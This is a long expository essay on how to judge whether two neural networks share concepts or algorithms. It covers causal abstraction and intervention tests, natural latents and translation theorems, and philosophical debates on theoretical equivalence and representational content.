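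Sun and Toneva also prove limits on what can be inferred from similar representations. They define the distance between two interpretations as the greatest distance from any implementation of either one to the nearest implementation of the other. This is at most the sum of the distance between the two networks' representations, the spread of each interpretation's implementations, and some error terms. A vague interpretation has many widely spread implementations, which makes the bound loose. Similar representations are therefore better evidence that two networks share a detailed algorithm than that they share a loosely described one.

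### Several algorithms in one network

A single network can implement several algorithms at once, which is one reason to compare whole sets of implementations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such cases in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example is XOR, which Theiss and colleagues also used.

One algorithm for XOR checks that at least one input is on and that they are not both on. Another checks whether the first is on without the second, or the second without the first. Even a single unit can be hard to assign to a step in an algorithm, because two readings can fit its activity perfectly. Suppose its activity equals the number of inputs that are on. If an activity of 1 or more counts as "yes", the unit tests whether at least one input is on. If only 2 counts as "yes", it tests whether both are.

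Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR. By removing units and connections in every possible combination, they found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then assigned a logical operation to each unit in every way that fitted its activity, which gave an average of about 536 interpretations per circuit. They also started from two algorithms and searched the network for places where interventions had exactly the effects the algorithms predicted. They found 159 such places, with at least one for each algorithm.

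Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of places that matched an algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced these numbers, but the reduction levelled off after about four tasks.

These totals overstate the disagreement about algorithms, because they count one algorithm found in two places as two explanations. The circuit readings also only had to fit the units' activity, which is a weaker test than intervention. However, the 159 matches passed the intervention test perfectly and still did not determine which of the two algorithms the network follows.

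Méloux and colleagues compare the situation to Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which make the same predictions but appear to describe different underlying things. Sun and Toneva's principle allows a more precise comparison for algorithms, because it counts two as equivalent only if they share every implementation. The XOR network shows that two algorithms can share one implementation, but a different network might implement only one of them.

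### When any map is allowed

The number of algorithms that fit a network also depends on how freely researchers may relabel its states. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a circuit for the pairs task with two internal units, D₁ and D₂. D₁ tests whether the first pair matches, but no other unit uses the result. D₂ calculates the final answer directly from all four inputs. No unit tests the second pair, so the circuit does not seem to follow the three-step algorithm.

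But suppose we define B₁ as D₁, and B₂ as "D₁ and D₂ have the same value". If the first pair matches, D₂ is "yes" exactly when the second pair matches too. If the first pair differs, D₂ is "no" exactly when the second pair matches. In both cases B₂ correctly represents whether the second pair matches. The relabelling is also reversible, so it turns the circuit into the three-step algorithm. It looks strange only when we intervene, because setting B₁ to "different" requires setting D₁ to "different" and also rewiring D₂ to output "yes" when the second pair differs.

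Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that such a relabelling nearly always exists if it may be any reversible function of each layer's activity. Every algorithm for a task then matches every network that solves it. The theorem assumes that the possible inputs form a countable set, as texts do, and that every layer gives each input its own activity vector. Some activity at each layer must also be able to produce each possible output, and the network must be large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order. The interventions are limited to values that the network or algorithm could reach by swaps between real inputs.

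Roughly, the map can act as a lookup table. Because no two inputs produce the same vector, it can treat each combination of inputs separately and, for every swap, put the network in a state that produces the answer the algorithm requires.

Sutter and colleagues tested whether training could find such maps in practice by replacing the rotation in distributed alignment search with a reversible neural network. On the pairs task, the rotation matched the three-step algorithm much less closely in the third layer than in the first two, while the reversible network matched it almost perfectly in all three. The reversible network reached more than 80% accuracy even when the weights of the network being studied were random.

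In the tests on indirect-object identification, the Pythia network with 410 million weights began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible map gave nearly perfect accuracy from the start. An untrained network cannot be following the algorithm in any useful sense, so the high accuracy must have come from the map. Accuracy with a rotation followed the network's own accuracy more closely but was sometimes higher, so even a rotation may learn part of the task.

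None of the maps worked for one algorithm, which copies the first object of the pairs task before calculating the answer. Accuracy stayed near 50%, which is chance. The researchers think their reversible network was too small to find the right map, since the information seems to be present in the layer.

Philosophers have encountered a similar problem. Bertrand Russell held that science reveals only the structure of the world, a form of structural realism. *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (2025) notes a similarity between structural realism and the way researchers talk about networks discovering the factors behind their data. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman objected that knowing only structure is knowing almost nothing. Suppose we know only that some relation arranges four things in a ring. We can list any four things and define a relation that holds between each thing and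 the next, and between the last and the first. The description is therefore true of any four things, so we know only how many there are. To know more, we would have to know which relation is meant.

The analogy with neural networks is close, because if any reversible map is allowed, saying that a network implements an algorithm means only that it gives the right outputs and meets some general conditions, such as one on its size. The causal criterion then adds very little to the behavioural one. Sun and Toneva similarly conclude that if researchers may choose any level of detail, networks that behave alike always have equivalent interpretations, since any two networks with the same outputs share the interpretation "calculate the output from the input in one step".

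Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that, on simple accounts of computation, almost any physical object implements almost any program. David Chalmers and others replied that an implementation must also have the right causal structure. Surprisingly, this requirement does not remove the problem. Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that Sutter and colleagues' theorem applies even when the map has to preserve causal structure.

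### Which maps to allow

The obvious remedy is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations, but this assumes that networks encode information linearly, which is often what researchers want to find out. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences, for instance, have learned encodings that no linear map can separate. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is independent reason to expect linear encoding. In other cases, they know of no principled way to weigh a better match against a more complex map.

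*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) starts with a network in which each concept already has its own block of coordinates. It proves that any match built on those blocks is preserved by any reversible change within each block, followed by any reordering of coordinates that can take the same values. Every other change of coordinates breaks at least one possible match.

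Their example has two units that can each be on or off, and each stands for one concept. Suppose we change the first unit so that it is on when exactly one of the original two was on, and off otherwise. We can still translate every intervention so that its effects match. But switching the original first unit off now means copying the second unit's value into the first, instead of setting a unit to a fixed value. The first concept also now depends on both units.

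The relabelling of D₁ and D₂ mixes two units in much the same way, so the theorem helps explain why the relabelling seems suspicious. However, rotating a trained network's activity also mixes its neurons, and Geiger and colleagues used such a rotation to find the three-step algorithm. Zaghw and colleagues explain how to carry an existing match over to new coordinates. Their theorem does not specify how to choose the original blocks, and it allows arbitrarily complicated maps inside each block.

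If no class of maps is right for every purpose, researchers can at least state which class they used. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), which presents a method for evaluating causal explanations of networks, treats the map between interventions as part of the explanation being tested. Yao and colleagues made a similar demand about changes of coordinates. To meet such a demand, researchers who claim that two networks share an algorithm would have to specify the level of detail as well as the maps.

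Méloux and colleagues also consider whether a unique explanation is necessary. An engineer who wants to predict or change a network's behaviour may not mind having several explanations that work equally well. Having several is less helpful to someone asking whether two networks share a concept, because the answer could depend on which explanation of each network they compare. In the experiments, neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation, so choosing the simplest would not settle the question.

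Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that a network matched to an algorithm through a very complicated map does implement the algorithm, in a minimal sense. The map describes exactly how to control the network, at least in principle. But they don't think every implementation makes a good explanation. People usually want to know what a system will do with inputs nobody has tried, or after further learning. If a child solves the pairs task for shapes and faces by the three-step algorithm, and can tell an upward arrow from a downward one, we would expect the child to solve it for arrows too. A map that works as a lookup table gives no reason to expect a network to extend to new inputs in this way.

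There is some evidence for this reply. Sutter and colleagues' flexible maps had low accuracy on sentences with names that had not appeared in the maps' training data. Geiger, Harding and Icard also cite Huang and colleagues, who used only linear maps and found that locating an algorithm's variables in a network helped them predict whether the network would succeed on altered versions of a task, such as comparing prices in a different currency. But the test depends heavily on how different the new inputs are. The flexible maps were still accurate on new sentences as long as the names were familiar, so a researcher who tested them only on such sentences would have concluded that an untrained network follows the algorithm.

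## The view that structure in the world guarantees shared concepts

The behavioural, coordinate and causal criteria all compare one system with another. A fourth view starts with what the systems have learned about. If a single quantity in the world accounts for everything that two observations have in common, a learner that predicts both may have to track that quantity, whatever the learner's internal design. *Natural Abstractions*, a review of John Wentworth's research on this idea, describes the broad form of the claim, the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that many different cognitive systems learn similar abstractions.

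Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a narrower result. They start from the problem, which they trace to Quine, that two theories can make exactly the same testable predictions but have very different internal structures. Predictive success alone therefore doesn't guarantee that one agent's concepts have counterparts in another's. Wentworth and Lorell ask which parts of one agent's picture of the world any equally successful rival must also contain, without arguing that the rivals are really one theory.

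### Mediation and redundancy

Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, use probabilities to predict the same two observations, X₁ and X₂. These could be two halves of a photograph or readings from two days. Each agent explains the observations with a latent, a variable that neither agent observes directly. Wentworth and Lorell define two properties that a latent Λ may have.

Λ mediates between the observations if they are independent once Λ is known:

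P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

For instance, the first hundred rolls of a loaded die help predict the next hundred only because they carry information about how the die is loaded. Someone who already knew the bias would learn nothing about the later rolls from the earlier ones.

Λ is redundant if each observation on its own is enough to work it out. The colour of a bicycle is redundant across small patches of a picture of its frame, since any patch shows it. Wentworth and Lorell measure how far a latent falls short of redundancy using entropy, the average uncertainty about something in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit and a known fact has 0. The redundancy error is H(Λ|Xᵢ), the entropy that remains in Λ given observation Xᵢ alone.

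A natural latent has both properties. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Any sizeable portion of the gas gives almost the same estimate of the temperature, and someone who knows the temperature can learn almost nothing more about one portion from the exact state of a distant one.

### A mediator determines any redundant variable

The central theorem is that if one latent, Λ′, is redundant and another, Λ, mediates between the observations, then Λ determines Λ′. Roughly, this is because both observations carry the information in Λ′, and any information they share has to pass through Λ.

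The exact case has a short proof. Because Λ′ is redundant, one can calculate it from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone, and the two results always agree. Suppose that, for some fixed value of Λ, Λ′ could still be either "red" or "blue". Then X₁ would sometimes indicate red, and X₂ would sometimes indicate blue. Because the observations are independent given Λ, both would sometimes happen at once, and the two results would disagree. Since they never disagree, Λ′ can have only one value for each value of Λ.

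When the conditions hold only approximately, the uncertainty about Λ′ that remains given Λ is at most ε_med + 2ε_red, where ε_med is the mediation error (a KL divergence) and ε_red is the larger of the two redundancy errors.

Wentworth and Lorell work this out for a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol tosses it 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times, and notes the median of each batch, which records whether heads or tails came up more often. The bias mediates exactly between the batches. The first batch's median is nearly redundant, because the second batch usually has the same one. On average, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's median, nearly all of which comes from coins that are close to fair. A thousand tosses locate the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is uncertain mainly for the roughly 6% of possible coins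 whose bias is within 0.03 of one half.

The theorem then implies that knowing the bias leaves at most 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits, of uncertainty about the median. Someone who knew the bias and guessed the likelier median would be wrong at most 6% of the time. The 0.12-bit bound is looser than necessary, because the first batch determines its own median exactly and so only one of the two redundancy errors is above zero. Counting the errors separately halves the bound to 0.058 bits.

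The median is not a natural latent, because it does not mediate between the two batches. If the first batch has 900 heads, the second is much more likely to have 900 heads than 600, even though the median is the same for either count.

### The translation theorem

Alice would like to know that her latent is a function of Bob's, without knowing what Bob's is. Wentworth and Lorell make three assumptions:

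- Alice and Bob give the same probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂, though they may disagree about everything else.
- They divide what they observe into X₁ and X₂ in the same way.
- Alice's latent mediates between X₁ and X₂, and so does Bob's.

Under these assumptions, Alice's latent is a function of every latent that Bob might have if, and only if, hers is natural.

The "if" half follows because Bob's latent mediates, Alice's latent is redundant, and a mediator determines any redundant variable. The "only if" half depends on which latents Bob may choose. He could choose X₁ itself, which trivially mediates because once X₁ is known, X₂ can't help predict it. If Alice's guarantee covers this choice, X₁ must determine her latent. Bob could equally choose X₂, so X₂ must also determine her latent, which makes it redundant.

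Three fair coins, A, B and C, give an exact example. The first observation shows C and A, and the second shows C and B.

| Alice's latent | Does it mediate? | Uncertainty left by X₁ | Uncertainty left by X₂ | Natural? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | Yes | 0 bits | 0 bits | Yes |
| C and A | Yes | 0 bits | 1 bit | No |
| A constant | No | 0 bits | 0 bits | No |

C is natural, so any mediator Bob uses must determine it, even if it doesn't store C explicitly. For example, Bob might record A and whether C matches A, which together determine C. If Alice's latent is instead "C and A", Bob may use only C. His latent then doesn't determine how A landed, so her translation is missing exactly 1 bit. The last row shows why the theorem has to assume that Alice's latent mediates. Without that assumption, her latent could be a constant, which every latent determines but which is useless as a concept.

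*Why Care About Natural Latents?* applies the result to a neural network that has learned to predict a loaded die as well as Alice does. If a researcher finds activity vectors that mediate between the first hundred rolls and the next hundred, those vectors must approximately encode the die's bias, possibly along with much else. If either hundred rolls alone would be enough to estimate some activity, the bias determines that activity, which might record only how often the die shows a 1 or a 2. Activity with both properties carries the same information as the bias.

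This approach treats the network as an agent that assigns probabilities. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* concedes that nobody is likely to find explicit probability tables inside a network. The hope is that the mathematics still applies because a network behaves enough like an agent that uses such tables.

### When the observations are noisy

Exact natural latents are rare. Consider two fair bits that agree 90% of the time. If Alice uses the first bit as her latent, it mediates, and X₁ determines it completely. But X₂ leaves an uncertainty of

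−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

This is a real gap in the translation, because Bob might be using the second bit as his latent.

No other choice removes the gap entirely. All four combinations of the two bits can occur, so a rule applied to the first bit and a rule applied to the second always agree only if both give one fixed answer, whatever the bits are. A constant answer does not explain why the bits usually match. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) shows that a little noise is enough to leave only a constant. In its example, the second bit copies the first, except for a 1% chance that a fresh random bit replaces it. The two variables share 0.955 bits of mutual information, but no variable that both observers can calculate with certainty contains any of it.

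The same post connects natural latents to older measures of common information. For the bits that agree 90% of the time, Gács and Körner's measure, the most information that both observers can extract with certainty, is 0 bits. The mutual information, or how much one bit reduces uncertainty about the other, is 0.531 bits. Wyner showed in the 1970s that the simplest latent that fully explains the match carries 0.873 bits. This latent is a hidden fair bit, and each observation is a copy of it with an error rate of about 5%. An exact natural latent exists only when all three measures are equal.

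A sequel, *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026), derives what this costs. It defines an observation's remainder as the information about the latent that the other observation would still add. (Unlike the entropy measure, this ignores any randomness in the latent that neither observation reveals.) For any latent and any pair of observations,

sum of the two remainders = information in the latent about both observations − mutual information + mediation error

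With the first bit as the latent, the sum is 1 − 0.531 + 0, or 0.469 bits, which matches the gap above. With Wyner's hidden bit, it is 0.873 − 0.531, or 0.342 bits, the lowest value possible for a latent that mediates exactly.

More data does not always help. Suppose Alice and Bob each see a long run of rolls of the same loaded die. Wentworth and Lorell offer the die's bias as an intuitive example of an approximately natural latent. But adding Bob's run to Alice's doubles her data and halves the variance of her estimate, which gives her another half a bit of information about the bias, whether each run has a thousand rolls or a million. Rounding the bias would help them agree on a value, but would leave part of the resemblance between their runs unexplained.

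The post finds the best possible compromise for pairs of Gaussian (bell-curve) measurements. In one case, leaving 7% of the agreement unexplained reduces the remainder by 40%. The series' *Introduction* says that the world is not even approximately Gaussian and treats the Gaussian case as a toy example that allows exact answers.

The two measures of error also correspond to two kinds of latent. A deterministic latent is a function of the observations, while a stochastic one may contain extra randomness. The translation theorem needs the deterministic kind, but the stochastic kind is easier to look for in data. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* claimed in August 2025 that whenever an approximate stochastic natural latent exists, so does an approximate deterministic one. A step in the proof was invalid, and a new proof appeared in August 2026.

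### Agents that almost agree

The theorem tolerates small errors in mediation and redundancy. It is less robust to violations of its assumption that Alice and Bob make the same predictions, and separately trained networks almost never meet that assumption exactly.

*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) gives a counterexample. A channel receives a million random bits and outputs a million more. Alice is almost certain that the output is a perfect copy of the input, while Bob is almost certain that it is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in a quadrillion, so the KL divergence between their predictions is only about 50 bits in either direction. For Alice, the whole million-bit message is a natural latent. For Bob, the input and output have nothing in common, so the empty latent is natural. Both latents meet their conditions to within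 about a billionth of a bit.

Nielsen and colleagues found a similar weakness in KL divergence when they studied image classifiers. One reply to the counterexample is that Alice's and Bob's beliefs were never close in any ordinary sense, since they would bet against each other at enormous odds on whether the output matches the input. Some readers of the post also doubted that robustness is desirable here, because a single decisive experiment can rightly change how scientists divide up a subject. If Alice and Bob instead give nearly the same probability to every event, and her latent has only a few possible values, the guarantee still holds with a small extra error, because the entropies can't differ by much.

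The post also offers a partial repair, which constructs different natural latents for Alice and Bob. The two agents then roughly agree on what each value of a latent implies about the observations, but the bound on their disagreement gets worse as the number of observations grows.

### What a guaranteed translation leaves open

Definitional equivalence allows translation in both directions, as with the theories of < and ≤, but the guarantee for natural latents usually goes only one way. If Alice's latent is C and Bob's is "C and A", Alice's can be determined from Bob's, but not the reverse. The translation is reversible only if Bob's latent is also natural. Even then, it covers a single variable, while definitional equivalence covers everything that can be expressed in the two theories.

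A definition in logic is also a finite formula, whereas here the translation can be any function. Suppose both observations display the same two large prime numbers, Alice's latent is the pair, and Bob's is their product. Each latent determines the other, so both are natural. Multiplying the primes is easy, but nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the product. Someone who could read only Bob's latent would have all the guaranteed information in a form they couldn't use. *The Plan* (2025), an annual update on Wentworth's research programme, acknowledges that the theory covers what information agents need to pass around much better than how they represent it.

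Another gap is that the proof allows Bob to use a raw observation as his latent. An agent that stored the position and velocity of every molecule in one corner of a gas would have a latent that determines the temperature, even if it never calculated or used the temperature. So the theorem guarantees that the information is present, but it does not guarantee that the agent has a concept that works across many inputs and tasks, or that the information affects what the agent does.

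Wentworth and Lorell give informal reasons to expect training to favour natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, so it is useful to a system that can pass only limited information between its parts. It is also the largest redundant variable, which makes it useful when some of the system's inputs are missing or unreliable. These predictions are reasonable, but only experiments on trained networks can test them.

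The theorem also doesn't determine what a latent refers to. If a lamp comes on exactly when coin C lands heads, "C landed heads" and "the lamp is on" carry the same information and pass the same tests. Similarly, for an agent that sees the world only through a camera, a diamond and a perfect picture of a diamond could correspond to the same latent.

### Concepts that outlast a theory

Wentworth and Lorell hope that natural latents can also explain which scientific concepts survive a change of theory. Philosophers of science have studied this question under the name of reduction. In 1961 Ernest Nagel proposed that an older theory reduces to a newer one if the older laws follow logically from the newer ones plus bridge laws, which connect the terms of the two theories. "Temperature is the average kinetic energy of molecules" is a typical bridge law. A natural latent would connect the theories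 in a similar way, with the advantage that scientists could look for one before anyone had invented the newer theory.

Nagel's account had trouble even with textbook cases. Galileo held that falling bodies near the ground accelerate at a constant rate. Newton's theory implies that this acceleration decreases slightly with height, so it contradicts Galileo's law rather than entailing it. Nagel later allowed approximations, but Paul Feyerabend had already raised a deeper objection in 1962. He argued that a scientific term gets its meaning from the whole theory around it, so successive theories may be incommensurable, meaning that they have no common vocabulary in which to compare them.

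Mass is the usual example. In Newton's mechanics, a body's mass is the sum of the masses of its parts and doesn't depend on how they move. In relativity, heating a sealed box of gas increases the box's mass, although each molecule keeps the same rest mass. No relativistic quantity has all the properties of Newtonian mass, so a critic can doubt that the two theories share one concept of mass.

The theorem suggests a limited answer. Suppose someone carefully weighs the same slow-moving object twice. Newton's mass is approximately natural over the two readings, because either reading reveals it and it explains why they agree. A relativist whose theory also explains the agreement must have a latent that approximately determines the same number. The guarantee doesn't extend to particle accelerators, where the theories predict different things, and it doesn't require "mass" to mean the same in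 both. The two theories also disagree slightly about slow objects, but the difference is far too small to affect a reading on an ordinary scale, so the assumption of equal predictions is reasonable for such readings.

Temperature raises a different difficulty. In an ideal gas, it corresponds to the average kinetic energy of the molecules, but the light inside a hot oven also has a temperature and contains no molecules. Philosophers call this multiple realisation, and Lawrence Sklar and others have used it to argue against any simple bridge law. Natural latents seem to handle this case better than bridge laws. If the air and the light in an oven are in equilibrium, we can estimate the same temperature from either, which is what redundancy requires.

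It is harder to explain why temperature in one oven and temperature in a distant star are instances of one concept. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* raises the same question about the redness of a marker pen and of a car. Its theorem shows that a latent that is robustly natural over a mixture of cases is also natural over each case. It does not explain when separate latents, one for each case, combine into a single concept.

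The most technical objection concerns the limits physicists use to recover an old theory from a new one. They often let some quantity in the new theory shrink to zero or grow without bound, and the transition can be abrupt. As the speed of light grows without bound, general relativity leads to the curved version of Newtonian gravity from the 1920s, rather than to Newton's original theory of forces. Whether this recovers Newton's theory depends on whether the two versions are equivalent, which philosophers dispute. In optics, treating light as rays predicts infinite brightness along the curves where rays focus, but real light forms fine fringes there. Robert Batterman argues that explaining such patterns requires ideas from both the ray and wave theories, since waves produce the fringes but the geometry of the rays determines where they lie. On this view, physics is a patchwork of theories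 for different scales, and a learner at one scale might not arrive at the concepts that suit another.

The translation theorem requires only that the two theories make equal predictions about two observations and that each has a mediator, so it doesn't need a smooth limit. It therefore applies away from the bright curves, where wave theory can reproduce whatever natural latents ray theory had, but not near them, where ray theory's predictions are wrong. The patchwork picture is a bigger problem for the natural abstraction hypothesis, which requires that very different learners would find the important concepts at every scale.

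Defenders reply with an example from the physics of gases. *The Plan* points out that each collision between molecules multiplies any uncertainty about their velocities. After a short time, an observer who began with even slight uncertainty can make predictions about the gas only from its energy, volume and number of molecules. This would be true for a human, an alien or a superintelligence, because it follows from how the gas behaves. Critics answer that physicists still have to choose how finely to divide the possible states of the gas, and that some quantities, including entropy, depend on this choice. But the choice does not affect which quantities the collisions conserve, so the defenders' argument seems sound for gases.

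The argument may not extend far beyond them. A comment on *Natural latents the concepts* points out that no single atom of a dog reveals that it belongs to a dog, so "dog" is redundant only across larger pieces, or across the right small ones, such as strands of DNA. The theorem takes the division into observations as given, and a good division for "dog" is easiest to find if one already has the concept. Another comment on the post raises a related worry about circularity. It contrasts starting from the fact that dogs are things with the history of thermodynamics, which began with puzzles about heat and arrived at its concepts later.

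The view may be even harder to defend for concepts that matter for human values. One reader of *The Plan* argues that "love" and "humour" depend on how human minds work, so a differently built mind might have little reason to form them. An AI that predicts people well would still need a variable that explains their behaviour. But it would have to contain an equivalent of "love" only if separate observations each revealed what people mean by the word, and nobody has yet shown that any observations do this.

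## The view that no formal match fixes content

Clark Glymour counted two theories as equivalent only if each could define the other's vocabulary. In 1982 Lawrence Sklar objected that theories can match in this way and still be about different things. *What theoretical equivalence could not be* (Teitel, 2021) quotes Sklar's example, in which one theory consists of the sentence "All lions have stripes" and the other of "All tigers have stripes". Exchanging "lions" and "tigers" turns each theory into the other, and the two are equivalent by every formal criterion for sentences. But they are about different animals, and one could be true while the other was false.

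### One equation for a cart and a circuit

The mathematics that pollen grains share with share prices is a more scientific example. Li gives another, in which the match is easy to follow in detail. A spring of stiffness k pulls a cart of mass m towards its resting point, while a resistance of strength b slows it down. The cart's distance x from the resting point obeys the equation

mẍ + bẋ + kx = 0

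where ẋ is the cart's velocity and ẍ its acceleration. An electrical circuit with a coil, a resistor and a capacitor obeys

Lq̈ + Rq̇ + q/C = 0

where q is the charge on the capacitor. The table matches the two and gives each pair the same value.

| Cart | Circuit | Value in both |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from resting point, x (metres) | Charge, q (coulombs) | 0.1 at the start |
| Mass, m | Inductance of the coil, L | 2 |
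| Resistance to motion, b | Electrical resistance, R | 0.4 |
| Stiffness of the spring, k | 1/C, where C is the capacitance | 8 |

Once released, the cart comes back to the same side about every 3.1 seconds, each time getting 73% as far as before. The charge goes through the same numerical values at the same times. The cart's energy of motion, ½mẋ², also matches the energy in the coil's magnetic field, ½Lq̇². Someone who had only the equation and the numbers could not tell whether they described a cart or a circuit.

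Engineers used to build circuits like this one to predict how mechanical systems would move. The charge in such a machine stands for a distance, even though the circuit is no different from one that stands for nothing.

### Equivalence as sameness of interpretation

Several philosophers have concluded that two theories are equivalent only if they have the same interpretation, but they disagree about the role of formal criteria. In 2014, Kevin Coffey gave formal criteria the smallest role. As Weatherall describes his view, equivalence depends on whether we take two theories to describe the same things, with the same structure and the same laws. This would explain why philosophers disagree about the two versions of Newtonian gravity, since they interpret the force version differently. It would also explain why the two versions of electromagnetism passed the formal test only after philosophers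 added arrows for changes of gauge.

Nguyen (2017), in *Scientific representation and theoretical equivalence*, draws on research into how scientific models represent things. He argues that two models have the same content if they have the same target and support the same claims about it. Which claims a model supports depends on its users' interpretational schema, a rule for turning facts about the model into claims about the target. For example, people who know the London tube map use it to see how stations are connected and ignore the distances between them on the paper. A newcomer who also reads distances from it will draw false conclusions about London. Both use the same map, so comparing its formal properties could not reveal the difference. Nguyen nevertheless offers his account as a supplement to the formal ones, not a replacement.

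De Haro (2019), in *Theoretical Equivalence and Duality*, makes a formal match part of the definition. He separates a bare theory, which is mathematics without physical meaning, from its interpretation, a map from the mathematics to the world. Suppose that d is an exact match between the states of two formulations, and that i₁ and i₂ are their interpretations. The formulations are physically equivalent if, for every state s,

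i₁(s) = i₂(d(s))

Celsius and Fahrenheit meet this condition, because the match d takes 20 to 68 and both numbers stand for the same temperature. The cart and the circuit do not meet it. There d takes 0.1 to 0.1, but the first number stands for a distance and the second for a charge.

De Haro developed this approach partly with Jeremy Butterfield. Their *On symmetry and duality* (2019) describes dual theories as exactly matching representations of a common core. Butterfield's *On Dualities and Equivalences Between Physical Theories* (2018) argues that such theories can still differ in two ways. They may have different subjects, like the cart and the circuit, or they may contradict each other about the same subject, as when two versions of Newton's mechanics specify different states of absolute rest.

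Many philosophers make an exception for dual theories of everything. If each theory describes a whole universe, there seems to be no second subject with the same structure for the other to describe. Butterfield replies that the theories could still contradict each other about the one universe. For example, one duality in string theory matches a space that closes up on itself with radius R to one with radius 1/R, and the two theories could be read as disagreeing about the radius. He claims only that this reading is defensible. The argument for the exception does not apply to neural networks, because they represent limited subjects and other subjects could have the same structure.

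Butterfield compares the general problem to one about words. A criterion of equivalence has to allow for synonyms, such as "electric" and the French "électrique", and definitional equivalence and the looser criteria do this. But it also has to allow for homonyms, such as the two meanings of "bank", and loosening it further does not help with those. The toy networks A and B contain both. The cheque sentence has a different vector in each network, as synonyms are different words with the same meaning. Its vector in B is also the vector for the reeds sentence in A, as a homonym is the same word with a different meaning.

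### Whether formal criteria still help

Defenders of formal criteria can reply that a match was never meant to be sufficient. Glymour used definitional equivalence only as a necessary condition, to argue that certain theories are not equivalent. Weatherall adds that recent work requires the two theories to make the same predictions. This requirement excludes the cart and the circuit, because a ruler and an ammeter measure different things.

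Teitel argues that even this combination is not enough. In a universe with Newton's absolute space, one person could claim that the universe's centre of mass is moving at 1 metre per second, and another that it is moving at 2. Their claims have the same form and no observation could distinguish them, but at most one is true. A formalist could answer that the difference between the claims is meaningless, but that is close to the positivists' view, which most formalists reject.

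Formalists could add a third requirement, but Teitel thinks this leads to a dilemma. If the requirement comes close to sameness of meaning, it makes the formal match redundant. If it comes close to sameness of predictions, formalists still have to explain why meeting all three requirements should guarantee sameness of meaning. Hilary Putnam, for example, suggested that the match should also preserve explanations. But what a theory explains depends on what it means, and people who think two theories differ in meaning will usually think their explanations differ too.

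Formal criteria might still be useful as necessary conditions. *A Middle Way on Theoretical Equivalence*, a 2022 conference abstract, suggests that some kind of structural equivalence is needed for complete equivalence in physics. Teitel objects that philosophers who use formal criteria now put most of their effort into proving that theories match, which would be strange if a match could not show that the theories are equivalent.

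Weatherall's best defence is that interpretation is difficult. Comparing the two versions of gravity formally showed that their equivalence depends on whether different potentials represent different situations, and someone who only asked what each version means might have missed this. Interpretations can also be worded in different ways, so deciding whether two are the same raises the original question again. Dewar (2023) makes a related criticism in *Interpretation and equivalence; or, equivalence and interpretation*, arguing that philosophers often treat a theory like a work of foreign literature, as though its equations had no meaning until someone matched them with another text.

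This defence is compatible with Teitel's main point. A formal match can show exactly which decisions about meaning are still open, even if it can't settle them. A formal match between two networks may similarly give researchers a reason to look for a shared concept and a detailed proposal for which parts correspond.

### What could give a network's activity its content

Teitel starts by observing that people can use any symbol or equation to represent almost anything. A community could even write ordinary English but use a certain font to mean "not". So one can find out what x stands for in an equation by asking the physicists who use it.

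Engineers do not assign meanings to a trained network's internal activity, and if a researcher relabeled a direction from "dog" to "horse", the network would work as before. If the activity has content, something other than the label must provide it. Williams and colleagues describe this problem as the search for a theory of content, and ask whether content comes from a vector's relation to the network's inputs, its outputs or something else.

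The simplest theory is that a state represents whatever it carries information about. If some activity occurs whenever a picture contains a dog, it represents dogs. Landau and Keren explain why the philosopher Jerry Fodor thought this was not enough. The activity also carries information about every earlier stage, such as the pattern of light that the dog reflected. Suppose also that a horse in poor light sometimes produces the same activity. We would like to call this a mistake, but if the activity represents whatever produces it, it represents "dog or badly lit horse" and is correct when a horse produces it. Fodor called this the disjunction problem. A theory of content must therefore explain how a representation can be wrong.

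A second theory bases a state's content on how the state is later used. The charge in the engineers' circuit stood for a distance because somebody read it and used it to predict a distance. A network's later layers similarly use the activity of earlier ones to produce an answer. If later layers respond to the badly lit horse as they would to a dog, for example by making the word "barks" more likely, that is a reason to say the network has mistaken the horse for a dog. But if the response suits wolves as well as dogs, use alone may not determine whether the activity represents dogs or dog-like animals.

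Other theories, called teleosemantic, appeal to function. Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske argued that a state represents what it is supposed to indicate, or to help the system respond to, and that this depends on history. A heart is supposed to pump blood because pumping blood helped earlier animals with hearts survive and reproduce. Similarly, a state can have the function of indicating dogs but fail to perform it, so these theories allow for mistakes.

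Function does not always determine a single content either. A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things, and this habit helped its ancestors because such things were often flies. Philosophers still debate whether the brain state that triggers the snap represents a fly, food or a small, dark, moving thing. Language models raise a similar question because they are trained to predict text. A direction that separates true statements from false ones might have become useful because it tracks what is true or because it tracks what people tend to assert. The difference matters to anyone who wants to read a network's beliefs.

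Donald Davidson's Swampman is a problem for theories that base content on history. Lightning strikes a swamp and happens to produce an exact copy of a living person. The copy behaves just like the person but has no evolutionary past, so on the historical view its brain states represent nothing. Similarly, if a random number generator happened to produce the weights of a trained network, the two networks' activity would be identical for every input, but only one would have a history of training. On the historical view, even this perfect formal match would not give them the same content.

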